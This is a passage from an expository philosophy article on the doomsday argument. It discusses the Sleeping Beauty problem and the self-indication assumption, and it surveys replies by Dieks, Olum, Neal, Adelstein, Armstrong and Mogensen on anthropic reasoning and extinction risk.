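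Ackermans replied in June 2026 with an argument meant to use only principles that Lewisian halfers accept. In his scenario, Beauty has a lucid dream on Monday morning and another on Tuesday morning, however the coin lands. Nothing in the dream is evidence about the coin, so while dreaming she should give heads a probability of 1/2. Since she can't tell which day it is, part of that 1/2 must go to "heads and Tuesday". When the researchers wake her, she can rule that possibility out, so her probability for heads falls below 1/2, which contradicts Lewis's answer of 1/2. If she gives the two days equal credence and treats the day and the coin as independent, she starts with 1/4 for each of the four combinations and ends with 1/3 for heads.

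One could block this by moving all the credence in "heads and Tuesday" to "heads and Monday", as some double halfers do. Ackermans uses an example to show how strange that rule is. You know that it is June but not which day, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, you will die within five seconds unless it is 1 June. If you survive, ordinary conditionalization makes you about 97% confident of tails, but the rule gives you a credence of 1/2 that the coin landed heads and it is 1 June.

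Ackermans also found that Schwarz's result depends on a detail of the experiment. In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's version they erase it in either case, so after heads she wakes on Wednesday with no memory of Monday, and her Sunday plan has to cover that waking too. Schwarz's averaging rule then gives a credence of 1/3 on Monday, while in Elga's version it gives 3/7. The versions differ only in what Beauty remembers on Wednesday, which should hardly affect her credence on Monday.

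Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over occasions that Beauty can't tell apart, which restores the answer of 1/2 in all three versions. The repaired rule also gives halfers a reason to answer differently when Beauty dreams. But if she also cares about the accuracy of her beliefs after she learns that it is Monday, then on one common way of scoring accuracy, her best credence on waking drops to about 0.42. The dream argument doesn't apply to Schwarz's own version, because after heads Beauty would remember Monday in her Tuesday dream.

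Ackermans (2024) presented an earlier version of the dream argument in *Sleeping Beauty*, aiming to refute every form of halfing. The 2026 paper concedes that the argument does not refute double halfing, but holds that the view has other problems. The argument does challenge Lewisian halfers, though they still have replies.

### Where the analogy breaks down

An answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem would settle the doomsday argument only if the two problems are alike in the ways that matter. One difference is that Beauty is a single person who wakes repeatedly, whereas humanity consists of many people. Bostrom tests whether this matters with a variant in which Beauty wakes only on Monday, but if the coin lands tails, a second person with the same apparent memories is created on Tuesday. If each should think they are equally likely to be either person, the probability of being the Monday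 person given tails is still 1/2, and the calculation is unchanged. Some philosophers, including Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton, treat duplicated people differently from repeated wakings, and a thirder who agrees with them could resist Dieks's first conclusion.

The doomsday argument has no counterpart to Sunday, and this difference matters more. Lewis argues for 1/2 because Beauty had that credence on Sunday and has learned nothing relevant since, and Schwarz's calculation also begins on Sunday. But no human being had a credence about extinction before having a place in history. The doomsayer needs 10% to be the right credence for someone who doesn't know when they live, and an argument for keeping an earlier credence can't show that it is. So someone who is a halfer only for Lewis's reason is not committed to the doomsday argument, contrary to Dieks's second conclusion.

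Elga's argument also depends on knowing the chance of heads. For humanity's future, the nearest equivalent is an estimate, as of a given date, of a risk that still lies ahead, such as an approaching asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth. If humanity's fate depends on a fact that is already fixed but unknown, we have no such chance to use in Elga's argument. Widstam discusses a proposal by the philosopher Alastair Wilson that Beauty should be a thirder about a coin toss but a halfer if the number of wakings depends on a fixed fact, such as whether an odd or even number of stars will be visible. Someone who followed Wilson could be a thirder in the original problem and still accept a doomsday shift about fixed facts. Darren Bradley objected that most arguments for 1/3 apply equally well to the stars, and that the two cases intuitively deserve the same answer.

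If the coin lands heads, Beauty still exists on Tuesday, although she is asleep. Elga's argument doesn't depend on this, but other arguments for 1/3 do. Schwarz accepts one that starts with four equally probable combinations of coin and day, and removes "heads and Tuesday" because Beauty finds herself awake. He notes that Fred's case is different, since no second Fred exists if the coin lands heads, and that Fred's evidence on waking arguably supports a credence of 1/2 in heads. If Fred then learned that he was on the moon he would reach however the coin landed, conditionalizing would raise his credence in heads to 2/3.

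We are like Fred in this respect. If Doom Soon is true, nobody sleeps through the centuries after extinction, so "Doom Soon, and I live late" was never a possibility that anyone could rule out by waking up. The dream argument fails to carry over for the same reason, since it depends on Beauty dreaming on a day when heads would keep her from waking. A thirder who relies on either argument has not yet shown that the doomsday argument is ineffective. Elga's reasoning carries over only if a dated estimate of extinction risk deserves as much authority as a coin's known chance of landing heads.

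## Whether the answer depends on the self-indication assumption

Dieks's figures would follow immediately from the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. But SIA has consequences in cosmology that many philosophers find absurd, and any answer to the doomsday argument that relied on SIA would have the same consequences. Dieks says that his answer does not rely on it.

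The dispute goes back to Dieks's first article on the subject, *Doomsday—or: The Dangers of Statistics*, published in the Philosophical Quarterly in 1992. Leslie replied in the same issue with *Doomsday revisited*. On the archive page *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says he believes Dieks had the idea behind SIA first, but complains that the article neither explained it clearly nor included the calculation showing that it exactly cancels the doomsday shift. Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page showed the exact cancellation in 1994. Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) gave a short version of the proof and a long defence of SIA, and also credited Dieks with the idea.

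### Olum's proof

P(H) is the prior probability of a hypothesis H, and N(H) is the number of people who ever live if H is true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

1. By SIA, P(H, given that you exist) ∝ N(H) × P(H).
2. By SSA, P(your birth rank, given H) = 1/N(H).
3. Therefore P(H, given your birth rank) ∝ 1/N(H) × N(H) × P(H) = P(H).

In the running example, the self-indication assumption changes the odds of Doom Soon against Doom Late from 1:9 to 1:9,000. Updating on your birth rank then multiplies the odds by 1,000, which returns them to 1:9.

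Olum defends the first line with an experiment. Many volunteers wait in separate rooms while the experimenter flips a fair coin. She then moves ten of them into numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks them at random, you are 100 times as likely to be picked on tails, so once picked you should be 99% sure of tails. If you then learn that your room number is ten or less, you should go back to 50%. If she had guaranteed you a place, being picked would not be evidence about the coin, and a room number of ten or less would make you 99% sure of heads.

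Olum thinks our existence is like a random selection. A doomsayer would have to believe that they in particular were bound to exist. Everyone in a numbered room can reason this way, but at most ten people can have a guaranteed place.

Thomas doubts that such stories support SIA. Even if the world had drawn its population at random from a stock of possible people, you might be certain of your own existence before considering any evidence. In that case, your existence could not be evidence for anything.

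### "A closet supporter of SIA"

Commenting on the 2001 preprint, Bostrom argued that the credences Dieks needs must agree with the self-indication assumption (SIA), and so called him "a closet supporter of SIA, although he would vigorously deny that". Dieks denied this in the abstract of the revised paper.

The two routes do lead to the same odds:

| Route | Starting point | Odds without the date | Odds with the date |
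|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1:9, leaving one's own existence out of account | 1:9000 | 1:9 |
| Dieks | 1:9, knowing the date | 1:9000 | 1:9 |

A follower of SIA starts with a credence that ignores whether anyone exists to hold it, then adjusts it for the number of observers. Dieks instead starts with the forecast of someone who knows the date and works back to the credence that person would have without knowing the date. The number of people enters his calculation only through the probability of finding oneself at a particular date.

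Thomas proves from conditionalization and his principle about known chances that someone who doesn't know their place should weight each hypothesis by the expected number of places they might occupy. This weighting resembles SIA, but Thomas derives it instead of assuming it. So even though Bostrom is right about the credences Dieks ends up with, Dieks can be right that he never assumed SIA. But Bostrom objects to SIA because of its consequences, so Dieks still has to show that he avoids them.

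### The Presumptuous Philosopher

In Bostrom's best-known case against SIA, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers on T1 and a trillion times as many on T2. The physical evidence favours neither, and the physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes T2 a trillion times as likely as T1. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that the philosopher would still believe T2 even if the experiment refuted it, since the chance of fraud or error is much greater than one in a trillion.

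Olum accepts the philosopher's reasoning if the theories start out equally likely, but he suggests that they may not. A crank might claim that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies "on other planes", and we should not believe this merely because it implies so many observers. Perhaps a theory's prior probability should fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the advantage from SIA. Olum would have to limit this penalty to the size of the universe. If it also applied to the number of future people, the prior probability of Doom Late would fall by a factor of 1,000 and the doomsday argument would succeed again.

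The following analysis applies Dieks's principle to this case but is not his own. Suppose first that the physicists know their number in a catalogue of all observers, in which T2 adds names after the end of T1's list. They also know that their number is on both lists. Their even odds are then like a dated credence, and they have no reason to raise the probability of T2. A follower of SIA would agree, because knowing the number cancels the advantage SIA gives T2 for having more observers.

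Real physicists know that they are on Earth, but they have no such number. Dieks could then treat the even odds in either of two ways:

- The even odds are what the physicists should have if they knew their number. Without it, they should favour T2 by a trillion to one, just as the philosopher says.
- The even odds are right for the physicists as they are. The philosopher is then wrong, but learning a number on both lists would make T1 a trillion times as likely as T2, which is a doomsday argument about the size of the universe.

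Dieks holds that we can learn probabilities only from experience. This fits the second option better, since physicists compare theories without knowing any catalogue number. He would then not support SIA, though he would have to accept an enormous shift in a situation that nobody is likely to face. Thomas takes the opposite view of a similar case. He imagines that late doom would produce a million distant groups of people, each duplicating the population that would exist under early doom. Although nobody could find out which group they belonged to, Thomas accepts that they should be extremely confident of late doom.

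Leslie's objection to SIA raises the same choice with a theory from astronomy. L. S. Marochnik proposed in 1983 that planets form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, and the Sun appeared to be at about that distance. If a tenth of the galaxy is at that distance, the Sun's position seems to favour the theory by ten to one over a rival on which planets are everywhere. But a follower of SIA must first count ten to one against the theory because it allows fewer observers, so the Sun's position only brings the odds back to even. Olum accepts this result, though he admits it is counterintuitive. Dieks would have to ask whether astronomers who found the two theories equally plausible had already taken the Sun's position into account.

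None of this affects the original doomsday argument, where Doom Soon and Doom Late differ only in how many people come after us. Under each hypothesis, exactly one person has our birth rank, so knowing our rank is enough to identify our position.

### Neal's alternative

Neal rejects both SSA and SIA. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, you update on everything you know, including all your memories, but treat it only as evidence that *someone* with those memories exists. This removes the need for a reference class, a need Neal considers the worst feature of the doomsday argument. He finds it ridiculous that our chances of colonising the galaxy should depend on whether we count apes, or descendants with computers in their brains, as members of our class.

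You know from your memories roughly when you live, and so your approximate birth rank. The 60 billionth person exists under both Doom Soon and Doom Late, and the tiny probability that this person has exactly your memories is the same under both. The odds of Doom Soon to Doom Late therefore stay at 1:9. If you forgot the date, any of 200 trillion people might have your remaining memories under Doom Late, compared with 200 billion under Doom Soon, and the odds would fall to about 1:9000. Neal's method gives the same figures as Dieks's, provided that people in other periods could have had those memories. But Neal starts from a prior that leaves out your particular memories, whereas Dieks starts from a dated forecast.

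Neal's method also tends to favour T2, because a universe with more observers has more chances of producing someone with your memories. He defends this preference when two theories agree on the size of the universe but disagree about how densely observers fill it. When they disagree about its size, he thinks the thought experiment supports no clear conclusion. The preference stops growing once a universe is so big that someone with your memories is almost certain to exist. Neal roughly estimates that such a universe would have to be about 10^30,000,000,000 times as large as the part we can observe.

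### Does every alternative to SIA lead to doomsday?

Adelstein (2024) argues in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* that nobody can reject SIA and escape the doomsday argument. If a world with more people is no more likely to contain you, learning your birth rank shifts probability towards a small total population, and nothing offsets that shift.

Adelstein thinks the doomsday argument has absurd results. Suppose that a random number generator will pick a number from 1 to 50, and that a bomb will destroy the world only if the number is 47. Otherwise, humanity will have an enormous future. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument should expect the generator to pick 47.

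Keeping the same credence before and after learning that one is early, as a double halfer would, does not work as an escape. Adelstein argues that because a late rank would prove that the population is large, an early rank must be at least slight evidence that it is small. In the running example, someone with a 10% credence in Doom Soon and no idea of their rank has about a 10% chance of finding that they are early enough for both hypotheses to be possible. If their credence would stay at 10% in that case and fall to zero otherwise, they should expect it to average about 1% after they learn their rank, so they have no good reason to hold 10% now.

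This is a strong argument against double halfers, but Dieks already accepts its main step, since his odds change when he learns the date. Adelstein would probably say that this makes Dieks a follower of SIA. However, the argument shows only that Dieks's credences match SIA in this case, not that he must treat existence as evidence or apply the same weighting to theories about which he has no dated estimate.

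Adelstein also defends the presumptuous philosopher with a thought experiment in which either all of a googolplex of eggs or only a few million will hatch into people. If you hatch, you have excellent evidence that they all did. But the eggs serve the same purpose as Olum's volunteers, and Thomas's doubt applies to them too, since we have no reason to believe that people exist in some form before they are born, as the eggs do before they hatch.

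Adelstein's other defence is better. SIA can make us confident that an unlikely past event led to many people existing, but we often infer unlikely past events from present evidence. The doomsayer, by contrast, is confident about a random future event merely because of what it would lead to.

### Estimates of extinction risk

Like Dieks, Thomas would not adjust a good dated estimate. His principle covers known chances, but he suggests extending it to judgements of plausibility. Someone might judge how likely a hypothesis is by imagining an angel in heaven who has not yet looked at the universe. The angel knows where he is, so even this apparently neutral judgement is not that of someone who doesn't know their own location.

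In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) reaches a similar verdict without saying what anyone's credence should be. He asks which decisions people should make, given the ordinary probabilities and how much they care about one another. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She should pay up to 67 cents, as a thirder would, if she cares about her total winnings across all wakings, and up to 50 cents, as a halfer would, if she cares about the average per waking. The right price depends on what she values, and she can find it without settling the dispute about her credence.

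Armstrong applies this approach to doomsday and finds no reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities imply. Someone who rejects Dieks's account of undated credences could still accept this conclusion. But Armstrong's and Dieks's methods both need an initial estimate of the risk, and neither supplies one.

SIA can raise estimates of extinction risk in another way. Adelstein discusses an argument by Katja Grace about why we see no alien civilisations. Something must make them rare, and this "filter" could come before or after a species reaches our stage. If it comes after, more civilisations get as far as ours, so SIA favours the hypothesis that the main danger is still ahead. Adelstein accepts that SIA has this tendency but doubts that it makes doom likely. SIA also favours an infinite universe, where an early and a late filter would leave the same infinite number of observers.

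For Dieks, this is another case in which our position is partly unknown, because our birth rank among humans doesn't tell us which of the inhabited planets we are on. If he assumes that forecasters' actual odds between an early and a late filter already take into account what they know, he has no reason to raise their estimate of the danger, but someone who accepts SIA may have to. So whether Dieks implicitly relies on SIA could affect a practical estimate of extinction risk, even though it makes no difference to the original doomsday argument.

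### Importance instead of birth rank

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) presents a new doomsday argument based on how important we are. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference any action open to them could make to the value of human history. Some writers believe we live in a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet secured its future by spreading to other planets. If they are right, people alive now are more important than anyone who will come later.

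Mogensen supposes that 10 billion people live through the time of perils, and that humanity ends with either 100 billion people or 100 trillion. The important people are either 10% of everyone who ever lives or 0.01%. Under SSA, you are 1,000 times as likely to be one of them if humanity ends early. A 5% prior probability of early extinction therefore rises to about 98%, as in the older argument.

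Mogensen nevertheless thinks that the older argument fails. Suppose that SIA has multiplied the odds of the long future by 1,000. You also know "I am here now", and that exactly one person occupies this place and time on either hypothesis. By SSA, this divides the odds by 1,000. "I am here now" also entails that you were born before anyone who exists only in the long future, so learning your birth rank adds no evidence. But it doesn't entail that you are important. Mogensen concludes that your importance is further evidence for early extinction, and that SIA cannot cancel this evidence because "I am here now" has already offset SIA's increase in the odds.

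This use of "I am here now" is doubtful. Bostrom rejected a related argument by Bradley Monton because everybody finds themselves somewhere. If that alone were evidence for a smaller population, everyone would have it whatever they observed. Without this step, SIA can still cancel the shift from importance.

Mogensen's own figures raise another problem. If "I am here now" shows that you are among the 100 billion people who exist on both hypotheses, and 10 billion of them are important either way, your chance of being important is 10% on both. Learning that you are important therefore doesn't change the odds, even though you couldn't have deduced it from "I am here now". To get a second shift, Mogensen would have to assume that the important people could have lived at any stage of a long history, which would make it surprising to find them near the beginning. But before a species spreads across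 a galaxy, it is likely to develop weapons that could destroy it, so we should expect the important people to live near the beginning.

Dieks's reply also applies when the 5% comes from studying present dangers. A forecaster who has surveyed nuclear and biological weapons has already used the facts that make people alive today important, and would count them twice by then updating on that importance. Mogensen allows that if you know you live on Earth during the time of perils, your importance might give you no further evidence. He objects only that "I am here now" is less informative than that, but Dieks's forecaster knows the more informative fact.

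The reply doesn't cover someone who based the 5% only on how long other species have lasted. Discovering that the next few centuries may decide humanity's future would give that person relevant new information, and they would have to revise the estimate by examining the actual dangers.

Mogensen leans towards concluding that we have much less influence over the long-run future than we think, rather than that we should expect extinction. If we do have so little influence, we are not unusually important, and a premise of the argument is false. A forecaster who follows Dieks can still believe both that the risk of extinction is 5% and that people alive today could reduce it.
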